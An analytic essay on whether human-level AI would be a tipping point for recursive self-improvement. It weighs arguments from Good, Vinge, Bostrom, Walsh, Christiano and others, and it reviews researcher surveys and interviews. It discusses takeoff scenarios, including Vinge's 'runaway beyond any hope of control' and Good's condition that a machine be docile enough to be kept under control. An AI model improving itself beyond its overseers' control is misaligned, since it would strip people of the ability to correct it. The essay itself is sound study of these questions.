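# Would Human-Level AI Be a Tipping Point? The Comparison with the Slow Evolution of Human Intelligence

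## The dispute and where it came from

Human-level AI is a machine that matches human performance across most intellectual tasks. Researchers disagree about what would happen after somebody built one. Many expect progress to speed up sharply, because such a machine could do AI research and help create better machines, which would do that research better still. Human-level AI would then be a tipping point, a level of capability that itself speeds up further progress without a matching rise in outside effort. Others reply that reaching human level would not guarantee this speed-up. Human intelligence took millions of years to evolve, and humans did not quickly make themselves smarter, so machines that reached the same level might also stay near it for a long time.

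Both sides cite the slow evolution of human intelligence. People who expect human-level AI to speed up progress attribute this slowness to natural selection, which engineers don't need to copy, while people who doubt it see a sign that intelligence is hard to raise, even for creatures that already have a lot of it.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps to build a better system, which then does the same. An intelligence explosion is very fast growth in machine capability caused by recursive self-improvement. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, describes it as each generation of machines creating more intelligent machines. Recursive self-improvement can also happen without an explosion if each round brings a smaller gain than the one before. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far above that level, and writers call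 it fast or slow depending on how long it takes. The *Superintelligence FAQ* illustrates a slow takeoff with a future in which AI reaches the level of an average person, but some people remain smarter than the machines for another fifty years.

None of this depends on whether the machine is conscious. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) point out that a machine can reshape the world to fit its preferences without being conscious, much as a chess program can pursue a win without being conscious.

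### Turing and Good

The comparison with evolution is older than the dispute. Alan Turing (1950) suggested that programmers write something like a child's mind and educate it, rather than try to write an adult mind directly. Finding a good child machine would take many trials, and he compared that search to evolution: the machine's structure corresponded to hereditary material, changes in the structure to mutation, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He hoped the search would be faster than evolution, because survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure advantages. An experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that fixes it, whereas evolution relies on random changes.

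Turing also borrowed an analogy from nuclear physics. A neutron that enters a small atomic pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but above a critical size the disturbance keeps growing. He thought most human minds were "subcritical", meaning that an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply, and that a smallish proportion were "supercritical". He asked whether a machine could be supercritical, but admitted that he had no convincing argument that it could, only the analogy. It is still a good analogy for a tipping point, and it puts ordinary human intelligence below the threshold.

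The statistician I. J. Good applied the idea of a threshold to machine design. In a report on brain-like machines, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once a machine was good enough, people could use it to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly occur at that point. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) added that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only a million of them in human form. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would probably cost many times more, but that reaching the level of a baby Newton would add only a small percentage to that cost. The builders could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far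 more economical one.

Good used "explosive" to describe development far faster than any previously seen in science. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a limit but doubted it, and he guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

Later writers quote the version in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine would design machines better than any person can. Good did not spell out the next step, which is that if people built the first ultraintelligent machine, a better designer than people should be able to build a better machine than that one. The new machine would be a better designer again, and the result would be an intelligence explosion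 that left human intelligence far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Some later quotations omit this condition, but the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) keeps it in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

The argument makes one round of improvement plausible, and probably a second, but it doesn't establish how large each round would be or how long it would take. A designer twice as good may face a problem four times as hard, in which case the rounds get slower even though the designers get better. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but an explosion in his sense depends on speed, and the steps above don't establish how fast improvement would be. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later restated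 the issue as a question about the growth rates of "cognitive reinvestment", which seems the right way to put it.

### Starting from the human level

Good's argument assumes a machine far more intelligent than any human. The present dispute is about a machine that only equals humans, so his argument does not apply without further assumptions. A machine that designs machines exactly as well as a person adds one more designer to a world that already has many. To speed up progress, the machine also has to be faster or cheaper than a person, or exist in far greater numbers.

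The philosopher Nick Bostrom started from the human level and appealed to these same advantages. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (Bostrom 2000, though some later authors date it to 2002), he predicted that the period in which machines and humans are roughly matched "will likely be brief". His main reason was hardware. Computing power had doubled every eighteen months to two years for half a century, a regularity known as Moore's law, and if it held, machines would keep getting faster after reaching the human level. Doubling every two years gives a factor of 128 in fourteen years, so by then machines could think more than a hundred times as fast as people. Better software might shorten the wait. Bostrom also noted that once one artificial mind exists, a copy costs almost nothing apart from the hardware to run it.

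This is a weaker claim than Good's, and it doesn't depend on a tipping point, because the doubling time is two years both before and after the machines reach the human level. It is also not obvious that speed is enough. Vinge had already asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog time, would produce any human insight.

Bostrom treated self-improvement separately and more cautiously. Machines might design their successors, which might design theirs even faster, but the easy gains might also run out, and he saw no clear way to predict which would happen. He sounded more confident in a short piece for Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009). However long it took to reach human-level AI, he wrote, the step from there to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond any human, was likely to be much quicker. In one route he described, a "seed AI" creates a smarter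 version of itself, which does the same, with each cycle faster than the last. The step to superintelligence then takes weeks or hours. Self-redesign that fast would require a tipping point, while fourteen years of Moore's law would not, though both are "brief" next to human evolution.

### Evolution as an argument for speed

Vinge had put evolution near the centre of his case in a 1993 article for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. He used the word "singularity" for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had earlier recalled John von Neumann speaking of ever accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, though Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress, not superhuman intelligence.

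Vinge drew an analogy with evolution. Animals can adapt to problems and even make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection works, because each option has to be tried out in the real world. Humans can try options in their heads, so Vinge held that they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. He argued that machines running such trials much faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and the lower animals. He expected "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

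Vinge gives no calculation in the passage for the figure of "thousands of times", though it is hard to dispute that human thought is faster than natural selection, since a person can redesign a tool in an afternoon. But he compares how fast the two solve problems, while the dispute is about how fast a thinker can raise its own intelligence. Humans were very good at solving problems for a long time without being much good at raising their own intelligence. Vinge did recognize that he could be wrong if people proved unable to automate the design work behind better hardware. The hardware trend would then level off, and the world would get some very powerful computers but no runaway.

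Stephen Hawking gave the comparison a much wider audience in December 2014. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he was answering a question about the software he used to communicate when he said that full artificial intelligence would start to develop without human help and would redesign itself at an "ever increasing rate". He added that people could not compete because slow biological evolution limits them. Hawking used evolution differently from Vinge. His point explains why people would fall behind a machine that kept redesigning itself, but gives no reason to think that a machine could keep doing so. He was also vague about how capable the AI would have to be at the start. The BBC's paraphrase, something that can "match or surpass humans", fits both Bostrom's premise and Good's. In the same report, Rollo Carpenter, who created the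 chatbot Cleverbot, took a calmer view and expected people to stay in charge of the technology for "a decently long time".

### Walsh's reply, and what "speeding up" means

Two years later, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, answered this line of thought in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016). He conceded a lot, predicting machines of superhuman intelligence within 30 or 40 years. He denied only that their intelligence would then run away, and thought people might have to program much of the improvement "painfully" themselves. He offered six arguments, among them that human intelligence is no special point on the scale, that being good at a task differs from being good at improving oneself, and that returns diminish. Someone can therefore accept that machines will surpass humans and still reject the idea that human-level AI would be a tipping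 point.

Walsh also raised what he called a mathematical quibble, though it matters more than that name suggests. People use the same words for different patterns of growth. Suppose a machine's capability starts at 1 on some agreed scale.

| Years elapsed | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth | Slowing growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 4 | 1.65 |
| 1.75 | 3.4 | 8 | 1.70 |
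| 2 | 4 | no finite value | 1.75 |
| 3 | 8 | – | 1.88 |
| 4 | 16 | – | 1.94 |

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, here one year, and follows the formula 2^t, where t is the time in years. Hyperbolic growth has a doubling time that shrinks as the quantity rises. Here the first doubling takes a year, the second six months and the third three months, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Walsh gives the example 1/(1−t), which has no finite value at t = 1; the column above uses 2/(2−t), the same curve stretched so that the first doubling takes a year. No real machine becomes infinitely capable, so growth can be hyperbolic only until a shortage of chips, power or ideas slows it.

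The slowing column follows 2 − 2^(−t) and matches Walsh's case in which each improvement is half the size of the one before. With a first gain of one half, capability approaches 2 but never exceeds it. Recursive self-improvement is compatible with all three columns.

"Accelerating exponentially" is therefore ambiguous. Exponential growth accelerates in the sense that it adds more each year than the year before, but its percentage rate is constant. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1975, as Walsh notes, and such a trend can run for decades without a tipping point. Someone who says that AI will accelerate exponentially after the human level may mean that capability will keep doubling at a fixed pace, or that each doubling will take less time than the last. The doubling time might also drop once, say from two years to six months, and then hold. That would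 count as a tipping point if the machines' own abilities caused the drop, even though growth was exponential before and after.

The older texts do not consistently distinguish exponential from hyperbolic growth. Vinge wrote of an exponential runaway, but he also imagined each new intelligence creating the next "on a still-shorter time scale", which would be hyperbolic if every step brought the same proportional gain. Bostrom's seed AI, with its ever faster cycles, would also grow hyperbolically under that condition, but his Moore's law argument clearly describes exponential growth. Hawking's "ever increasing rate" could describe either. Walsh's definition of the singularity he was arguing against required only exponential growth, so a steady doubling that began when a machine could redesign itself would have proved him wrong.

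He also cautioned that whether growth appears to accelerate depends on the scale of measurement. Unlike transistors, which can be counted, intelligence has no agreed unit, and Walsh assumed for the sake of argument that a reasonable measure exists. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts as one step, exponential growth becomes a straight line and the apparent acceleration disappears. Hyperbolic growth still accelerates on that scale and still becomes infinite at two years, though a scale with a fixed maximum would flatten even that curve.

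## What "human level" and "tipping point" can mean

People who call human-level AI a tipping point may be making any of four claims: that AI's self-improvement will become self-sustaining and keep speeding up its progress, that AI's capability will jump, that machines and people will perform about equally well for only a short time, or that the effects on society will be sudden. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (Eden, 2016) similarly divides "singularity" into acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence.

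Only self-sustaining improvement is a tipping point in the strict sense. People often make the other three claims alongside it and can easily mistake evidence for one as evidence for all four.

### Each claim without the others

AI improvement can become self-sustaining without a sudden jump in capability. A 2023 blog post, Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, starts from Codex, an OpenAI system that writes code, and supposes that it does 1 percent of the work of creating a new AI. Later systems might do 2, 5 or 50 percent, and a system that can do anything humans do could do all of it. Each system would bring the next one a little sooner, with no identifiable day on which capability jumped. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for this whole process, including the stage at which humans still do almost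 all the work, and also for cases in which the gains soon fizzle out. By that definition, recursive self-improvement has already begun, but it may or may not become self-sustaining.

AI can jump ahead without improving itself, as chess programs did in 2007. The research group AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* puts the chess jump at a bit over five years. Human programmers wrote those programs, and the jump changed little outside chess.

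Parity can be short without a jump or self-improvement. In Bostrom's argument from Moore's law, for example, machines pass people at a steady pace. Parity is also short in the forecast that Astral Codex Ten reported in 2023, where AI takes about three years to go from doing 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Parity can also be long when improvement is self-sustaining. If the first machine-designed generation of AI took thirty years to arrive and the next took twenty, progress would be speeding up, yet people could spend most of their working lives alongside machines of roughly their own ability.

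Gradual progress in AI can also have sudden effects on society. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a post on a discussion forum, describes AI that improves steadily but has no major economic effect until it is close to transforming the economy. Economic growth then changes abruptly.

### Christiano's output test

Economic effects are the easiest of these to measure, because statisticians already estimate world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano used world output to define a slow takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He expected a slow takeoff because he thought somebody would first build a slightly worse version of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a common name for human-level AI), and that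 even this version would transform the world.

Even in a slow takeoff, output has to double in four years, which means growing by about 19 percent a year, roughly six times its recent rate. AI Impacts lists the test alongside the definitions in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, where a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A takeoff that Christiano calls slow could be moderate by Bostrom's definition, so people who seem to disagree about takeoff speed may expect the same thing.

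A reply to *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* works out what the test implies if AI can replace human workers perfectly, so that world output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output stays at 1 and AI output triples every year.

| Year | AI output | World output | Growth in world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
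| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

World output almost doubles in the first four years, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling, so this takeoff barely counts as slow. If AI output instead grew tenfold each year, world output would rise by only about an eighth in the four years before it doubled in a single year, and the takeoff would count as fast.

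AI output in the table triples at the same rate throughout, with no tipping point. Growth in world output still rises sharply as AI output approaches the human total. The test therefore measures how suddenly the economy changes, not whether AI has begun to speed up its own progress. It also gives no result if AI causes a catastrophe before output has doubled.

### Which human?

In his "anthropocentric" argument, Walsh disputes that the human level is special. Intelligence ranges from cockroach through mouse to human, and also varies among humans, so he asks whether a machine must pass the average person or the smartest person ever. In his book *2062: The World That AI Made*, excerpted by Scroll.in, he adds two other possible thresholds: the smartest person in the room and the smartest who might ever live. Copernicus and Darwin showed that people are less special than they had supposed, and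 Walsh expects AI to show the same about human intelligence. He grants that some level of intelligence could be a tipping point, but sees no reason for it to be the human level.

The appeal to Copernicus is weak, because humans can be unremarkable as minds and still matter to a process in which they do the work. A better question is which human "human level" refers to, and the answer depends on the claim. If the claim is about sudden effects on the economy, ordinary workers matter more than geniuses. If it is about parity, the choice of human determines how long parity lasts, unless the whole human range is narrow, as some writers believe. If it is about self-sustaining improvement, AI researchers are the people who matter, because a machine would have to take over their work.

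Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give a reason to care about that group's level in particular. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. If AI systems reached expert level in AI research and cost about as much to run as today's systems, a single leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The supply of researchers would then no longer limit progress in the way it does now. The group's level matters because its members currently do the research. If another species did it, that species' level would matter instead. Whether millions of extra researchers would make progress accelerate depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

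The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy defends the human level as the tipping point on different grounds. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), he appeals to the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a person with unlimited time and memory could compute exactly what a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can. He takes this to make human intelligence equivalent to a universal machine, one that can run any program. But a home computer from the 1980s would also be universal if it had unlimited memory, and those computers didn't set off an intelligence explosion. If universality were enough, the tipping point would lie far below the human level.

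### Could the tipping point lie lower?

Walsh thinks a tipping point below human level is unlikely. In the Scroll.in excerpt, he argues that if a machine less intelligent than people could start the process of machines building smarter machines, people could probably simulate that machine today and use it to build a smarter one, so the process would already have started. If so, any tipping point must be at or above human level. It could be so far above that people are not smart enough to build a machine that reaches it.

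People can't build or simulate every mind less capable than their own, although the argument assumes they can. Walsh's readers were all more intelligent than mice, but none knew how to build a machine with all the abilities of a mouse. A person could in principle follow a simple program's instructions with pencil and paper, but too slowly to be useful. Less intelligent machines may contribute through speed and numbers. A million mediocre programs testing ideas day and night might find improvements that no human team has time to look for.

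"Below human level" also hides differences between skills. A machine might be worse than people at most tasks and still be good enough at AI research. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) describes a related suggestion by the engineer Eric Drexler that a research process in which AI tools did more and more of the work could become superhumanly intelligent without containing any agent with its own goals. Yampolskiy also cannot rule out self-improvement that starts below the human level.

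Another possibility is that people have already started the process and it is slow. Better computer chips run better software for designing chips, which Chan and colleagues mention as an earlier example of a technology that fed back into itself. This loop is not a runaway, as Walsh would presumably point out, but that shows only that nothing people have built so far was enough to cause one. The threshold could still be slightly beyond today's machines and below the general human level.

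Walsh's reasoning does hold against a narrower idea, that one person's general intelligence, at a person's speed, is enough for rapid self-improvement. People have had that intelligence for a long time without rapidly improving it. Yampolskiy observes that they even have access to their own source code, DNA, but don't understand how it produces their intelligence. He concludes that a machine might need well above human ability to understand itself, and that nobody knows how far above.

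### The only known designers

One reply to Walsh is that humans are special because no other creature on Earth can design new intelligence, and what humans design need not wait for reproduction and evolution. Walsh answers that this assumes people are intelligent enough to design a machine that can start the runaway, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. Even a superhuman machine might not be able to start one.

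This is a correct answer to anyone who claims that a runaway is certain. But a more modest version of the reply isn't circular. People have designed AI systems and repeatedly improved them, so human ability is evidently enough for some improvement. A machine with the same ability in the same work could contribute some as well. This version rests on observation but, like Good's argument, it doesn't establish how large the later gains would be.

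Everitt and colleagues answer Walsh with the physicist Max Tegmark's distinction between three stages of life. Evolution produces both the hardware and the software of bacteria. It also produces the human body, but people can redesign some of their software, for example by going to school. An AGI could redesign both. This is a good reason to expect machines to have more ways of improving themselves than people do. But it isn't a reason to expect a tipping point at the human level in particular, because engineers can also redesign the hardware and software of a pocket calculator.

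### The choice of scale

Chess illustrates Walsh's point that exponential progress looks linear on a logarithmic scale, because its Elo ratings use such a scale. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as many points as that opponent over a long match. Suppose a program gains 400 rating points every five years and always plays the same human, whose rating never changes.

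| Year | Program's rating compared with the human's | Points it scores for each point the human scores | Its share of all points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −800 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 5 | −400 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 15 | +400 | 10 | 91% |
| 20 | +800 | 100 | 99% |

All three columns describe the same games, but the rating rises in a straight line while the ratio of points grows exponentially. The share of points barely moves at first, rises fastest when the players are equal, and then levels off. It rises fastest there only because of how it is calculated, so a test that scores machines by how often they beat people can show a tipping point at the human level even when the machines improve steadily.

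The length of parity does not depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. If a program passes an average player in one year and the world champion in another, the dates are the same on every scale. Whether improvement is speeding up does depend on the scale, so researchers often measure something other than intelligence. Ord notes that recent models track the computational efficiency of AI, which determines how much work it can do with a given amount of computing power, and so avoid "extremely thorny issues" about measuring intelligence. He adds that such a model describes an efficiency explosion, and that somebody still needs to model an actual intelligence explosion.

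Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, makes the more basic objection that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be placed on a scale. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his site The Technium, he asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla, and says that science has no evidence for any such ranking. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person can do, and a calculator is better than people at arithmetic. Kelly thinks of intelligence as a space of many abilities, with human intelligence in one corner, so he calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept.

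That goes too far, because many abilities can be combined into one number. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did something like this when they defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" (quoted by Everitt and colleagues). But any such number depends on which environments count and how much weight each gets. If remembering where acorns are buried had enough weight, squirrels would score higher than people. Kelly is therefore right that "human level" has no meaning until somebody chooses the tasks and the weights.

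Kelly's argument is less successful against self-sustaining improvement, which doesn't depend on ranking minds on a single scale. It needs a machine that is good at building better machines, and one skill, or a small group of skills, might be enough for that. Kelly's own list of possible minds allows for this, since it includes both a mind that can make a greater mind but goes no further, and a mind that can make a greater mind that then makes an even greater one.

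Kelly also wrote that there was "zero evidence" of exponential improvement in AI, however anyone measured it. There is now such evidence. Chan and colleagues report that in 2023 the best systems could complete only AI research tasks that take human experts seconds, and that they now complete tasks that take experts hours to days, an increase of several hundredfold or more in about three years. This is progress on one measure, so it doesn't refute his point about the ladder.

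### "AGI is not a milestone"

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a threshold. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because its explosion was unmistakable and it changed the world at once. They expect that AGI's arrival will not be obvious and that its effects on the world will not be immediate.

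Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence that people could miss the arrival of AGI was the reaction to OpenAI's o3 model, which some commentators called a kind of AGI while others saw only marginal gains. *AGI is Here*, a later forum post, claims that current systems are "minimum viable AGI" and says earlier models might have qualified too. The term's meaning has changed since Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg popularized it in 2002. According to Jasmine Sun's *agi (disambiguation)*, Goertzel's definition required a reasonable degree of self-understanding and the ability to learn to solve unfamiliar problems. OpenAI's 2018 definition required systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can test this in a laboratory, because it depends on how society uses the system. If the law forbids AI to run large medical experiments on people, an AI cannot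 replace a medical researcher, however capable it is.

They also argue that AI's effects will arrive slowly. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread, because businesses had to develop products, train workers and reorganize. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual economic growth averaged below 3 percent. AI could exceed human ability on every test and still spread through hospitals and law firms only as fast as those institutions change.

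This is a strong argument against sudden effects on most of the economy, and Chan and colleagues partly agree. They accept that even generally superhuman AI may not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. But slow adoption is a poor argument against self-sustaining improvement, because the company that builds an AI system is also its first user. It can put an improved system to work on AI research almost immediately, without waiting for anyone else to reorganize.

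In that case, Narayanan and Kapoor expect research to run into other limits, including the cost of computing, the slow collection of real-world data, and researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas. They admit they could be wrong and want early warning systems for recursive self-improvement. They also say that AGI might exist while recursive self-improvement is still far off, "or vice versa". The second possibility is consistent with a tipping point below the general human level.

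By September 2026, Chan and colleagues judged that gains in research productivity had not reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion but that newer systems were probably approaching it. They define this threshold by how much AI speeds up AI research, so people can look for it without deciding whether a system counts as AGI.

### A superhuman mathematician that fails at other work

An AI system could prove theorems that the best mathematicians cannot, yet do worse than a beginner at nearly everything else, from planning an experiment to finding a bug in a program. Chan and colleagues think that AI could become superhuman in mathematics long before it is superhuman in general. They also give the milder example of GPT-6, one of the strongest current systems, which fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

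An AI system that excels only at mathematics is not human-level, because it fails at most intellectual tasks. It probably would not make AI improvement self-sustaining either. If mathematics were a tenth of the work in AI research and the system did that part instantly, people would still have to do the rest, and research would go only about 11 percent faster. A proof might reveal a much better way to train AI, but if the next system had the same weaknesses, people would still be doing most of the work. A system that excelled only at AI research, however, could start a self-sustaining process even if it failed at law, medicine and history.

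Whether an AI system's capability has jumped depends on how quickly it improved. If successive versions took fifteen years to go from school mathematics to research that no person can match, there was no jump. If the latest version made five years' progress at the earlier rate in a single month, its capability did jump, but only in mathematics.

This system has passed human level in mathematics but hasn't reached it in other areas. By the time a successor matches people at its weakest skill, its mathematics may have been superhuman for decades. Machines and people would then never have been equal in every skill at once. Bostrom's prediction of a brief period of parity would come true in an odd way, without any acceleration.

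The effects on society are the hardest to predict. Mathematicians would notice at once, but they produce a tiny share of world output, so Christiano's test would show almost no effect. Most new theorems would have no practical use for years, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. An exception would be a fast method for breaking the encryption that protects bank transfers, which criminals could use as soon as they had it.

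## What AI researchers expect after human-level AI

The best evidence on whether many AI researchers see human-level AI as a tipping point is a series of surveys led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts. She and her colleagues invited people who had recently published at major AI conferences, regardless of their interest in intelligence explosions. They ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, but did not publish the fourth round until September 2026. The answers on this subject hardly changed over the first three rounds.

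The 2016 and 2022 surveys went to authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) reports that about 4,271 authors were invited that year and 738 replied, a response rate of 17 percent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which added four more publication venues and offered participants $50 each. It reached 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 percent. Most questions went to only a random subset of participants, so about 300 people answered each of the 2023 survey's questions on an intelligence explosion.

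### The three questions

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the wording of the three questions, of which each participant saw only one. The first presents the argument that if AI systems "do nearly all research and development", improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. According to the argument, this feedback could make technology advance more than ten times as fast in under five years. Participants chose one of five probability ranges for how likely they found the argument "to be broadly correct".

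For the other two questions, participants assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, which happens "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is a higher bar than human-level AI, which only has to match people at most things. Participants first estimate how likely it is that the rate of global technological improvement will then "dramatically increase (e.g. by a factor of ten)" as a result of machine intelligence. They then estimate how likely it is that there will be machines "vastly better than humans at all professions", explained as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". For each question, they give one probability within two years and another within thirty.

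| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who rated the argument likely or quite likely (61–100%) | 29% | 33% | 29% |
| Share who rated it about even (41–60%) | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| Share who rated it unlikely or quite unlikely (0–40%) | 49% | 46% | 47% |
| Median chance of a dramatic speed-up within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Median chance of a dramatic speed-up within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
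| Median chance of vastly better machines within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Median chance of vastly better machines within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

About three in ten respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably right, which supports saying that many AI researchers believe it, but not that most do. Grace and colleagues point out that a majority has rated it at least "about even" in every round. In 2023 that majority was 53 percent, but 71 percent rated it "about even" or lower, and both figures include those who answered "about even." Overall, Grace and colleagues conclude more cautiously that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion to accelerate progress rapidly, but took the possibility seriously.

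### Even odds without a sudden leap

The median (middle) respondent gave the argument about even odds, while the median chance of vastly better machines within two years was only 10 percent. Different people answered the two questions, but the questions were assigned at random, so the groups probably held similar views and most of the gap must come from the questions.

The argument allows almost five years for progress to speed up, and it concerns the speed of progress, not how capable machines have become. Suppose the pace rises by the same percentage every year until it is ten times the old pace after five years. After two years, the pace is about 2.5 times the old one, and the world has made a little over three years' worth of progress at the old pace. After five years, it has made almost twenty years' worth. Even someone certain of all this could doubt that machines would be vastly better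 than people at every profession, from surgery to plumbing, after the first two years, and someone who gave it even odds would have more reason to doubt it.

The questions also have different starting points. In the argument, the speed-up begins when AI does nearly all research and development, while the two-year questions start from high-level machine intelligence. A researcher might expect AI to take over AI research years before it can do every other job. The speed-up could then be well under way, or even over, when high-level machine intelligence arrives, so that researcher might give a low probability to a further tenfold increase. Someone who gives a low answer to a two-year question therefore doesn't necessarily doubt an intelligence explosion. Grace and colleagues blur this difference when they describe the first question as covering the five years after high-level machine intelligence.

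The thirty-year answers are much higher. At least half the respondents put the chance of a dramatic speed-up caused by machine intelligence at 80 percent or more. That would be a tipping point in a loose sense, but the question doesn't require machines to keep improving themselves. Technological progress could become ten times faster and then stay at that pace. The surveys didn't ask about any date between two and thirty years, so someone who expects the change after three years could give the same answers as someone who expects it after twenty-five.

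### Wording and willingness to answer

Small changes in wording greatly affected other answers in these surveys. In 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. Another group, asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, gave a 50 percent chance by 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so a gap of almost seventy years is hard to justify. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused it, but one possibility is that the second group had just considered four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver.

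The form of the question mattered too. People asked to name the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50 percent chance of existing put it about 17 years away, compared with about 34 years for people who gave probabilities for fixed dates. The questions about what happens within two and thirty years all use fixed dates. If fixed dates have the same effect there, the surveys understate how likely researchers would consider rapid change if asked to name a year.

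The low response rates are another reason for caution. If researchers who found the argument likely were twice as willing to take part as others, the true share who found it likely in 2023 would be about 17 percent instead of 29. A bias that large seems improbable because the invitations described the subject only vaguely, and because Grace and colleagues looked for signs of response bias and found none that would change the results much. They also warn that expertise in AI does not imply expertise in forecasting.

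The median answers about what would happen after high-level machine intelligence also stayed the same between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, even though its forecast date moved thirteen years closer, from 2060 to 2047. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two rounds, which apparently led researchers to expect such machines sooner.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

Unlike multiple-choice questions, interviews can show why researchers hold these views. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

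The interviewers invited 182 researchers, and 25 accepted. Seven of the 25 had written papers that turned up in searches for terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", including papers critical of the idea. Eight came from conference workshops on related subjects, one of which was about models that improve themselves without human supervision. The other ten came through professional contacts and recommendations from earlier participants, who had been asked to suggest people who might disagree with them. This method was sensible for collecting a range of arguments, but it favoured people who already took the subject seriously, so the numbers can't be applied to AI researchers in general.

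All but two of the 25 were willing to discuss, or at least speculate about, an intelligence explosion as a natural result of AI doing AI research. The two exceptions disliked the term. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reported this more strongly, saying that all but two said automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. Being willing to discuss a scenario doesn't mean expecting it. Field and colleagues found scepticism about explosive growth, on technical grounds, in 16 of the 25 transcripts, although only two people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but that isn't a forecast either, since people can worry about something they think probably won't happen.

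The definition that participants heard described each generation of AI as creating the next "faster and better than the last time", which suggests a shrinking doubling time, but called the result exponential growth. Someone who expected steady doubling and someone who expected each doubling to take less time could both have accepted it, so it didn't help to separate their views.

Several participants explained where they thought a threshold might be. One researcher at a leading company described a "bootstrapping level", at which a model can evaluate and rank its own answers. The researcher thought that once models could do this, human researchers' time would no longer limit progress. Another company researcher expected a gradual change rather than something that "one day somebody will try" and get working.

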